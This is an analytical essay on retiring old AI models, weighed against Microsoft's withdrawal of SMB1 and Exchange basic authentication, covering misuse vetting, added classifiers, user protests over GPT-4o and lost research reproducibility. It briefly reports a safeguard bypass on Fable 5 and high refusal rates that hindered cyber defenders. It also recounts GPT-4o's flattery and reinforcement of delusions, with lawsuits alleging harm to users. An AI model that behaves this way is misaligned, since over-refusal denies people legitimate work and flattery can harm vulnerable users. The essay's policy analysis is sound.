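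OpenAI said it was ending fine-tuning because fewer customers needed it. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email to developers saying that newer models were "much better at following instructions and formats" and that written prompts were now cheaper and faster. Tessl, which published the article, sells tools for AI coding agents and so benefits if customers turn from fine-tuning to other methods, but the explanation is in OpenAI's own words. A developer who posted part of the announcement in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* suspected that the company was trying to save money. OpenAI did not mention misuse, even though it had needed special safety checks for fine-tuned models. Google still offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini models, and Amazon's cloud service offered it for Claude models.

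Fine-tuned models then turned out to have less time left than customers might have expected in May. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which customers could fine-tune, would shut down on 14 January 2027, along with every fine-tuned version of them. A customer that fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will be able to use the new version through OpenAI for about eight days. Digital Matters found that OpenAI would have no base model left on which these customers could retrain, so they will have to try to get the same results by giving a newer model written instructions. Microsoft, which has its own schedule, says fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o can run on its cloud until 31 March 2027.

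Customers with fine-tuned models have more to rebuild than most. One wrote in *Deprecation notice* that many people had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adjusting their fine-tuned models. Another said they would rather switch to Mistral, Chinese models or stable open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

### Fourteen months against nearly ten years

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026. The model's full name includes the date 29 September 2025. If that was its release date, the model was publicly available for fourteen months. Microsoft took about eight times as long to move SMB1 from deprecated to off by default. It listed SMB1 as deprecated in June 2013 and stopped installing the last part of it by default in the last edition, Windows 11 Home, in February 2023, nine years and eight months later.

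The gap is much wider if both periods are measured from deprecation. Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026, so customers had 61 days before retirement. Microsoft took about 58 times as long with SMB1, and anyone who needed the protocol could reinstall it afterwards. But requests to Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own service now fail.

Microsoft was slow to switch off SMB1 partly because it had to wait for other companies' copiers and network drives to support newer versions of SMB. An AI company's customers can usually switch models by changing the model's name in their software and testing the results. This may take an afternoon for a simple chatbot and much longer for a product built around one model's behavior. Sixty days' notice may be enough for many customers, but one with several such products could have to do this work more than once a year.

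## The case for treating SMB1 as a precedent

AI companies already withdraw old models much faster than Microsoft withdrew SMB1, but they rarely give safety as the reason. If SMB1 is a precedent, a known risk of misuse would be reason enough to switch off an old model for everyone who hasn't asked to keep it. No published work appears to compare old AI models with SMB1, though a few people compare them with outdated software in general.

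Airia's *Why Deprecated AI Models Are a Security Vulnerability* (2026) makes the most direct comparison, arguing that security teams should treat a deprecated model like software past its end of life. According to Airia, providers keep fixing newly found weaknesses in current models but not in deprecated ones, so an attack on an old model works for as long as anyone runs it. Airia sells a tool that finds deprecated models, and it offers no measurements to support this claim. The claim also may not hold for a hosted model, because the provider can improve the filters around an old model without changing the model.

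OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, takes a similar view. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns developers against models that nobody maintains, and compares the wider problem of outdated components to an entry on its 2021 list for ordinary software. OWASP and Airia worry mainly about outsiders who attack a company's own chatbot or agent, and say little about customers who set out to misuse a model.

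Security agencies have taken the strongest position on defaults. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, updated its guidance for software makers in October 2023 with partner agencies in a dozen other countries. Under the guidance, a product is "secure by default" if it resists common attacks "without end-users having to take additional steps to secure them". In a passage that could almost describe SMB1, CISA warns that supporting a feature "without a retirement plan, like a networking protocol" can leave customers exposed if they don't understand the risk of continuing to use it. It also tells manufacturers to prioritize clear upgrade paths over backwards compatibility.

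### The argument, tested on SMB1

Applied to old versions of any product, the argument runs as follows:

1. The old version carries a known risk.
2. A safer successor exists.
3. Most users do not need the old version.
4. People rarely change a default.
5. The old version should therefore be off unless someone deliberately turns it on.

SMB1 carried a known risk. Pyle began his 2016 appeal with MS16-114, a patch Microsoft had just released to stop attackers from crashing machines or running their own code on them. He wrote that anyone who needed the patch had "a much bigger problem", which was that they were still running SMB1. Six months later Microsoft had to release another patch, MS17-010, for the flaw that WannaCry used. CISA describes a general pattern in which a manufacturer fixes one flaw and similar ones come to light because it treated only the symptom. The premise of a known risk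 applies to older AI models only if they are easier to misuse than newer ones, which has to be measured.

SMB1 also had a safer successor, SMB2, which had been available for more than ten years when Microsoft changed the default. People who switched also got a faster protocol, because SMB2 made better use of fast networks and kept local copies of folder information. The replacement that an AI company names for a retired model is not necessarily safer.

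It is less certain that most people could do without SMB1. Pyle joked that nothing had gone wrong in 700 days without it, because he allowed nobody who needed it onto his network. Samba's developers heard from different users. In June 2017 one contributor feared that the change would break every network using NT4-style domains, a 1990s system for managing logins. Bartlett (2017), in *Disabling SMB1 by default*, replied that many of these were still in use, and that he kept finding "large organisations running on it". The premise may still hold, since it concerns only most users, but neither man had a count. CISA now recommends that manufacturers publish figures on the use of unsafe old protocols. An AI company could easily publish similar figures for its older models from its own records.

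Microsoft argued that organisations that did depend on SMB1 could easily spend more recovering from a malware attack than replacing their old equipment. This argument is a good one for persuading a hospital, which would suffer the attack itself. It is weaker for AI models, because the harm from misuse often falls on strangers. A customer who keeps an old model for convenience has little reason to consider that harm, so it matters more that the provider chooses the default.

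The evidence is strongest on defaults. From Windows 8.1 on, removing SMB1 was "trivially easy", in Pyle's words, but he was still begging people to do it three years later. CISA found the same problem with hardening guides, the instructions manufacturers give customers for making a product safer. The guides can be hard to find or follow, and some customers avoid upgrades because they fear something will break.

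Developers who use AI models behave in much the same way. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. After correcting for false matches with a hand-checked sample, Kim estimated that 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. In 94% of cases developers had written the model's name directly into the program. The 85 projects that went through more than one retirement were late just as often the second time.

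A late change doesn't always mean something broke. In the hand-checked sample, 40% of the genuine late changes were repairs to working products, while 45% were planned changes that mentioned no failure. The study could not count projects that never changed, so it may understate how long people wait. Longer notice seemed to help. After Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, between 79% and 98% of changes were late. The figure was 14% after OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, an older interface for building assistants. Developers had to rewrite code to leave that interface, which may also have made them plan ahead.

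Most Windows users who ignored the new default carried on with SMB2 or SMB3 and noticed nothing, whereas a developer who ignores an AI model's retirement gets error messages. Ignoring a retirement would be equally painless only if the provider moved customers to the successor automatically, and the successor might then behave differently in their products.

Even if all four premises hold, they support only a default that users can reverse. AI companies usually go further and shut the model down.

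### The downgrade argument

SMB1 could also harm people who never meant to use it, through the downgrade attacks that Pyle warned about. An attacker poses as the server and refuses the newer versions, so the client falls back to SMB1 and loses the protections of SMB2 and SMB3.

The user's security depended on the oldest version of SMB that the client would accept, even if the server was modern. Microsoft considered this risk serious enough to block SMB1 completely on Scale-Out File Server, a product for sharing folders from a group of servers. The risk is a reason to change the default regardless of how many people use SMB1.

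Requests to an AI model normally specify the version, so there is usually no negotiation for an attacker to interfere with. A developer can still set a product to fall back to an older model when the usual one is unavailable. Published research has not yet established whether AI services that fall back to older models lose protection in the same way.

The argument applies more directly to people who misuse a model on purpose. They don't need to trick anyone into a downgrade if they can ask for the old model by name. Stronger safeguards on the newest model will then stop them only if the old one is useless for their purpose. A provider's service, like an SMB client, may be only as well protected as the weakest version it still accepts.

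### Research on withdrawing deployed models

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for withdrawing a model after release. It recommends that developers prepare for dangers that testing missed, or that appear once users find ways to make a model more capable. A developer could block particular users, limit how many requests they make, filter outputs, turn off features such as fine-tuning, forbid high-stakes uses or shut the model down. Developers could also combine these measures.

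One of their tools, the allowlist, comes close to "off by default": a company keeps a model open to approved customers and closes it to everyone else. In an invented example, a company discovers misuse and cuts the number of requests customers can make each hour, but exempts approved ones such as emergency services. It lifts the limit several months later, after finding the culprits and adding other controls. The exemption is like a hospital turning SMB1 back on for one scanner, except that the AI company decides who is exempt.

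O'Brien and colleagues also explained why delay makes withdrawal harder. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many products could depend on either. Once customers have built on a model, a shutdown may break their software and send them to a competitor. The researchers advised companies to agree with customers in advance that a model might be shut down, and to prepare fallback systems. They thought regulation or industry standards might be needed so that cautious companies weren't put at a disadvantage.

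Their plan was for models that turn out to be dangerous, not for every model that has a safer successor. Most later work also treats withdrawal as an emergency measure. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need to set thresholds for acting and monitor their models continuously. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer with committing to take a model off the market as a last resort, but criticises it for not saying what would trigger this.

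*Beyond Training* (2026) is closer to the SMB1 argument. It classes retiring a model version on a published timetable as a safety control, along with slowing or suspending service to customers who misuse it. Four vendors offered some of these controls. On that view, an ordinary retirement has some safety value even if the company only wanted to free up computers, because it keeps the process for withdrawing models in working order.

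Emergency plans can also conflict with the SMB1 precedent by returning customers to older versions. The developer criticised for its vague triggers listed a return to a previous version as one response to misuse. If previous versions are easier to misuse, the company would be downgrading its own customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a company might also withdraw earlier versions if it was unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem.

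### Matching the steps

Most of the steps Microsoft took with SMB1 have a counterpart in how companies withdraw AI models, though some of the parallels are much closer than others.

| Step with SMB1 | Nearest counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|
| An audit setting logs devices that still use it | The provider's own records of who calls each model |
| Microsoft publishes a list of products that need it | None; a standard for publishing end-of-support dates is the nearest thing |
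| Windows uninstalls it after 15 days without use | A cloud service may cut off customers after 15 days without use |
| Users turn it back on themselves | Customers negotiate private access |
| Microsoft deletes the code | The provider shuts down the model or destroys the weights |

The rule about disuse is the closest match. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, new customers cannot start using a model once AWS has scheduled it for retirement, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity. Windows used the same 15-day period for SMB1. For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* adds a later phase in which the model's maker may raise the price, which gives even active customers a reason to move. OpenAI used a 60-day version of the disuse rule when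 it wound down fine-tuning.

Microsoft's *Model retirements* describes a policy for its cloud that resembles the company's first plan for SMB1. Deprecated models are closed to new customers but remain open to customers already using them.

Newer models on Bedrock, by contrast, are now on by default. Customers once had to activate each model by hand, but in October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), the company turned on all of its serverless models (those that customers can call without reserving computers). Customers still had to submit a one-time form to use Anthropic's models. A model on Bedrock is therefore available by default for most of its life and closes to new customers only when its retirement approaches.

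AI companies have much better audit data than Microsoft had, but a warning still has to reach someone who can act on it. Kim noted that an email may go to a contractor who set up the account, and found that some developers learned of a model's retirement only when their requests failed. Kim suggested putting the warning in the model's responses, where the customer's software could detect it. CISA likewise wants products to keep alerting administrators who use deprecated protocols.

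AI has nothing like Microsoft's public list of products that needed SMB1. Buyers of software that contains a model may be unable to find out which model it is. A standard called OpenEoX would help a little. OASIS Open's *OASIS Members Publish White Paper to Advance Global Framework* (2025) describes it as a common machine-readable format for end-of-support dates, backed by Cisco, IBM, Microsoft and others. SecurityWeek reported that its creators thought it could cover AI models too. But it would tell buyers when support for a model ends, and they would still need an inventory of the models in their products, which OWASP recommends keeping.

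The two cases differ most in how customers can turn the old version back on. According to AWS, requests to a retired Bedrock model fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's maker. This is hard on small customers with little bargaining power. But it helps safety, because a provider can check who is asking and why before it agrees, which Microsoft could not do with SMB1.

Final removal of an AI model can be quicker and more complete than it was for SMB1 if the company has kept the weights private. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers whose weights are published or leaked effectively cannot decommission what others build with them. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that even after a complete shutdown, biased decisions and work habits can outlast the system that produced them, and proposes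 that organisations trace and correct these as part of the withdrawal.

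## The case that an old model is unlike an insecure protocol

SMB1's users and its victims were mostly the same people. A hospital that left the protocol on exposed its own machines to worms. With an AI model, the attacker may be one of the provider's customers. A replacement model also behaves differently from the old one, and the provider runs both on its own computers, where it can add safeguards or cut everyone off at once. These differences weaken the comparison with SMB1 to varying degrees.

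### Customers who mean harm

Changing a default works on people who are not paying attention. Someone who wants an AI model to help with fraud or a cyberattack will turn an old model back on if it suits the purpose better, and other people will be harmed. A setting that anyone can change would therefore inconvenience honest customers without keeping the old model from those who would misuse it.

SMB1, like an old model, endangered people who didn't use it. WannaCry spread from each infected machine to others and disrupted hospitals it never infected. But the people running SMB1 were careless at worst, so turning it off by default could remove much of the danger without anyone checking who they were. To stop people from deliberately misusing an old model, however, the provider has to decide who may turn it on.

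AI companies expanded this kind of vetting in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity, where the skills for finding and fixing a flaw also help an attacker. They disagreed at first about how many people to admit. In April, OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying them, while Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

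OpenAI reorganised its scheme in August under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue lets approved people use general-purpose models without the outer filters that normally screen security-related requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, for teams that have permission to test systems by attacking them.

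OpenAI measured how often its models would complete advanced security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% with its normal filters and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, which removes those filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because Sol's training already led it to refuse nearly all of these requests. Access to a differently trained model made a much larger difference, and OpenAI reserved that access for the stricter tier.

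Individual applicants must verify their identity, have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and can withdraw approval from anyone who stops using the key. GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model, needs separate approval and accepts requests only from agreed network addresses. Under an earlier version of the scheme, OpenAI also barred organisations from passing their access on to customers, and said that paying would not be enough to get access to its specialist model.

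Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days is the target |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | Up to 75 | Two weeks is the target, but demand has caused delays |
| Specialized Access | Organisations testing critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | In depth, with the US government |

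Applicants for Red Team Access need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted report from a past test. Some uses, including extortion and election interference, are forbidden in every tier. Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it finds any.

Vetting can fail. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and had to remove access from some Daybreak Blue accounts. A company also needs the right checks in place before an emergency. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

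These schemes mostly control access to the companies' most capable models, and neither company appears to have put an ordinary old model behind similar checks. The closest example is GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI is keeping available to customers it has already approved until February 2027, but that was a specialist model with restricted access from the start. Vetting answers the objection in principle, but it would be burdensome to apply to a general-purpose model. Asking for a passport and a security key is reasonable when someone wants help testing a bank's defences, but much harder to justify when a shop wants to keep an old chatbot, unless the old model is considerably easier to misuse.

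### A replacement that gives different answers

SMB2 did the same job as SMB1. Microsoft publishes the SMB2 specification, so a copier manufacturer can check its product against it. A scan saved over SMB2 is the same file SMB1 would have delivered.

Developers have no specification that sets out what a new AI model will answer. Identical requests can produce different results, so OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tools to close on 30 November 2026 and told users to move their tests to another product, which gave some customers an extra problem this autumn.

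Changing only the model's name in a request can also change how the request is handled. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, used a medium level of reasoning by default and handled images differently when a request did not specify the level of detail. A developer who had relied on the old defaults would have to find these settings as well as test the answers.

Making a model safer can also take away something customers used, because safeguards often work by refusing requests, and some refusals are mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. If a safer model refuses legitimate work that the old one helped with, these customers lose something they relied on, whereas people who moved from SMB1 to SMB2 could still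 share folders.

The move from SMB1 broke things too, and even a fixed model version can still change. In March 2026 OpenAI corrected a fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that some results might improve. Customers who use the name "chat-latest" accept much larger changes. OpenAI replaced the model behind that name three times between early May and early August, although it recommended other models for finished products.

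This objection still seriously weakens the argument from SMB1, which assumes a safer successor that most people can adopt without loss. Customers cannot know whether a new model is such a successor until they test it. But the problem is mainly the burden on honest customers, which justifies giving them longer notice and letting them return to the old model temporarily. It gives little reason to keep an unsafe model open to everyone indefinitely.

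### Safeguards added after release

A provider may not need to withdraw an old model if it can make the model safer while keeping it in service. Organisations could also reduce the risk from SMB1 without removing it. Properly managed firewalls would have kept WannaCry out of the NHS, but each organisation had to manage its own. The provider of a hosted model can install one filter that covers all its customers the same day.

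Anthropic did this with Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June 2026, and the government issued its order three days later, after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government lifted its restrictions about three weeks after imposing them. The model returned on 1 July.

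When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Attackers wanted SMB1 as a fallback, whereas Anthropic falls back to an older model as a precaution, because it can usually do less harm. The precaution has limits. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. Anthropic took this as evidence that the technique had exposed no unusual ability. It also means that filtering one model does little to prevent a task that several unfiltered models can do.

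Fable 5 was a new model, so it shows only that a company can add a filter quickly after release. A case from ChatGPT involves an older model, GPT-4o. In September 2025, more than a year after its release, OpenAI began testing a system that moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5. After GPT-4o users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the change in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The following month, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) confirmed that the system could override a user's choice of a non-reasoning model.

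This protected people in distress and had little to do with deliberate misuse, but the same method could also work against misuse. Users might not regard such a safeguard as an alternative to withdrawal, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o available but stopped it from answering some messages, in the conversations where some users probably cared most about having it.

Other protections depend on the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 and, if so, limits sensitive content. An adult it mistakes for a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company. Because this kind of check applies to the user, a provider could use it with both old and new models.

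Filters need continuing work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after release, and that the company used the findings to improve them. Running the classifiers now takes less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight first check that reads a model's internal activity during every exchange and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. But internal activity differs from model to model, so a provider would presumably have to fit and test this check separately for each old model it kept.

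Providers do not always extend new safeguards to their older models. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced checks that sort requests by risk, at present mainly to catch dangerous biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high level of risk gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to GPT-5 if it continues, usually for seven days. One version of the document has the heading "Safety classifiers for GPT-5 and forward", and the document does not explain what protects earlier models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are among the earlier models still in the API.

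The additional safeguards in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* likewise apply only to models that it rates "High" or "Critical" for their ability to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI may well have decided that weaker models don't need them. That would be a sensible use of limited effort, but customers and outsiders can't check the decision for a particular old model without knowing what protects it. The ability to add safeguards is a strong reason not to treat a hosted model like SMB1, but a much weaker one if the provider has stopped maintaining them.

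### A closer precedent in hosted email

Microsoft could change what it shipped to Windows users, but it could not switch SMB1 off on a hospital's computers. It had far more control over Exchange Online, the email service it runs for other organisations. Between 2021 and 2023 it used that control to end basic authentication, an old way of signing in.

With basic authentication, a program sends the user's name and password with every request and often stores them on the device. This makes passwords easier to steal and makes it difficult or impossible to require a second proof of identity. The replacement, which Microsoft calls modern authentication, uses temporary tokens that work only for a particular application. In a May 2022 post in the series *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online*, Microsoft described basic authentication as one of the most common ways for attackers to get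 into its customers' accounts.

Microsoft first announced in 2019 that it would turn off Basic Authentication in Exchange Online. In February 2021 it postponed the shutdown for customers still using this method but kept disabling it for everyone else. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication and Exchange Online* (2021) then set a date for the remaining customers.

| When | What Microsoft did or planned | What customers could do |
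|---|---|---|
| From early 2021 | Turned basic authentication off where nobody used it | Turn it back on with a self-service tool |
| September 2021 | Gave about a year's notice to everyone still using it | Ask to keep it until the deadline |
| April to September 2022 | Planned trial shutdowns of 12 to 48 hours for selected customers | End the trial early |
| From 1 October 2022 | Turned it off for the remaining customers in random order, after seven days' warning | Turn it back on once for each email protocol, until the end of December |
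| First week of January 2023 | Scheduled the permanent shutdown | Nothing |

Emails and blog posts could not help an organisation that did not know an old program still depended on basic authentication. A short trial shutdown would reveal the problem while there was still time to fix it. Microsoft also sent monthly summaries of use from October 2021. AI companies could run similar trials to reach developers who would otherwise learn of a retirement only once the old model had gone, as some in Kim's study did.

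Microsoft said in May 2022 that nobody could have an exception after October, but by September it had decided to let customers give themselves a single extension with a fixed end date. Its September post explained that, even after three years, some customers still did not know about the change and others had not done the necessary work. Once the extension expired, neither customers nor Microsoft's support staff could turn basic authentication back on, according to Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online*.

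Microsoft made one large exception for SMTP AUTH, a way for programs and devices to send email, which it left alone wherever customers were using it. It later planned to end basic authentication for SMTP AUTH in September 2025, then moved the deadline to the spring of 2026, when it would have rejected a growing share of messages sent this way, reaching 100% on 30 April. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) reports that Microsoft dropped this plan too and would announce a final date in 2027.

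Microsoft will turn off basic authentication for SMTP AUTH by default for existing customers at the end of December 2026, according to its *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026). Administrators will still be able to turn it back on, as heise online's *Exchange Online* also reported. Four years after basic authentication was supposed to end, the part that customers found hardest to replace will only just have reached the stage SMB1 reached in 2017. Microsoft runs the service and could have cut people off on any day it chose, but it was still reluctant to break their email.

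Exchange Online is the closer precedent for how to withdraw a hosted model. Microsoft could see who was using the old method, start with customers who would not miss it, warn the others individually and make the final shutdown apply to everyone. The main process took a little over three years, much less time than withdrawing SMB1 but far longer than the notice AI companies now give.

Microsoft's retirement of basic authentication is a poor precedent for dealing with misuse. Basic authentication put customers' own accounts at risk, and its replacement delivered the same email, so customers had no reason to keep it once their programs worked without it. Microsoft could therefore safely let them extend their own access. An AI company could copy the trial shutdowns and the fixed extension for an old model with a known misuse risk, but it would have to approve each extension itself, because a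 self-service tool would also give misusers three more months.

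## The case for keeping old models available

Trial shutdowns and extensions give customers more time to prepare, but they still eventually lose the old model. Some people count this loss as a harm to weigh against whatever the withdrawal achieves. Anthropic acknowledges downsides for users and research, along with possible risks to safety and, more speculatively, to the models' own welfare.

### GPT-4o's two departures from ChatGPT

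The best-known protest concerned GPT-4o, which became the default for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, according to VentureBeat. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands of people objected within hours, many using the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model for paying users within days.

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI also promised substantial notice before any future removal, but in January 2026 it gave ChatGPT users fifteen days' notice before removing GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and settings for a friendlier tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If ChatGPT still had hundreds of millions of users, that was several hundred thousand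 people. The share was presumably higher among the paying users who could choose it.

OpenAI said it had improved GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to these complaints. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases it |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT for most users, then restores it for paying users |
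| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it from ChatGPT |
| 23 October 2026 | Shutdown date for the oldest API version |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned shutdown of the remaining general-purpose API versions |
| 26 February 2027 | Planned shutdown of the last versions for transcribing speech |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the #Keep4o hashtag during nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Some posts did both, and more than half fitted none of Lai's categories. One user who relied on GPT-4o in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another, who had named a companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

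Much of the anger was about having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights or consent (28% against 15%). Among the 31 posts with the harshest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%, though Lai treats this as only suggestive because the group is so small. A company could avoid some of this resentment by leaving the old model in the menu for a while, even if it planned to retire it later.

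The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general. But speakers of other languages complained too. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning and asked to have the earlier model back. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers more than 57,000 posts, and the largest group, about 30%, concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and their trust in OpenAI. Other posts were about issues any software customer might raise, including short notice, unready replacements and whether the company should keep old versions.

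### Attachment, and the lawsuits

Some critics see users' attachment to GPT-4o as a reason to withdraw it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon, then apologised for the wording but not the opinion. As VentureBeat summarised the reasoning, OpenAI had trained the model on people's ratings of its answers, which made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, and users then campaigned to keep it because it pleased them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a replaced companion, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". That fits many of the posts Lai collected, but not those from people who had built their work around the model.

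Families have alleged that GPT-4o caused harm far more serious than flattery. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Seven more lawsuits in November accused the company of contributing to suicides and delusions. OpenAI denied causing Raine's death.

The lawsuits concern people whom the model allegedly harmed while they were looking for help or company, whereas someone who misuses a model wants to cheat or injure others. Identity checks would have done little for these users, because they had nothing to hide. Turning the model off by default would also protect them poorly, since the most attached users would be the first to turn it back on. OpenAI's system for sending sensitive messages to a different model deals with the danger more directly.

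When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it did not mention the lawsuits or say that the model was unsafe. The retirement is therefore weak evidence that a company will withdraw an old model because of harm to users, and no evidence that it will do so because of misuse.

### Studies that nobody can run again

Researchers began to object in March 2023, when OpenAI announced the abrupt end of its Codex coding models, which about a hundred papers had used. In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan explained that a newer model is no substitute, because if a researcher repeats an experiment on a different model and gets a different result, there is no way to tell whether the cause is the change of model or a mistake in the original paper. OpenAI responded by letting researchers apply for access,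 but only for a limited time and without making clear who would qualify.

After OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, an early language model, Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich could no longer rerun the prompts from a study they had already published. Other researchers could inspect the data and code but could not generate the answers again. In *New methods for deprecating artificial intelligence systems will preserve history* (2024), Johnson and Obradovich accept that developers have a reasonable interest in restricting outdated models, but ask for ways to retire them that let research continue.

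*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the main archive of research on language processing. Of these, 20,575 used a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic whose weights the company keeps private. By June 2026, the companies had shut down at least one of the private models used in about a third of those papers, and all of the private models used in 1,348 of them. The total has almost certainly risen since then, because OpenAI planned to shut down GPT-4 in October, and more of the papers named GPT-4 than any other private model.

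Medical research has the same problem. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) collected 8,931 mentions of models in the summaries of biomedical papers. For 42% of these mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had retired it, partly because journals take so long to review and publish papers. The team extracted the model names with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI will remove from its own API in January.

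In the shortest-lived example, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) tested how consistently eight models on one commercial service described the structure of a prompt. Sarkar finished measuring on 11 June 2026. On 15 July the service withdrew four of the eight, including the second-ranked model, so nobody can now run the study as designed. The developers had published the weights of all eight, so another team could download them, but it would be testing them on a different system. Sarkar could still recheck many of the results because 293 of the models' original outputs had been saved.

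Keeping every model available would not make all this research repeatable. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that used OpenAI models. Thirteen had incomplete or unusable code or data. The team ran the other five, and partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of private models gave the exact version. It is also unclear how many of the 1,348 papers anyone would have tried to repeat.

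The loss matters most when the old model is the subject of the research. Researchers need old models to measure how quickly AI is improving and to test whether older ones are easier to misuse. *AI model history is being lost*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that retiring models also makes it harder to hold developers to account.

*Language Models as a Service* (2023) suggests requiring companies to support old models for longer, perhaps after an interval in which nobody can use them. Ordinary customers would have to move to a newer model during that interval, and researchers would get the old one back afterwards. A company worried about misuse could also check who was requesting access.

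### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has gone further than other developers in acknowledging that retiring models has drawbacks. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Customers cannot use a stored model, but Anthropic could put it back into service later.

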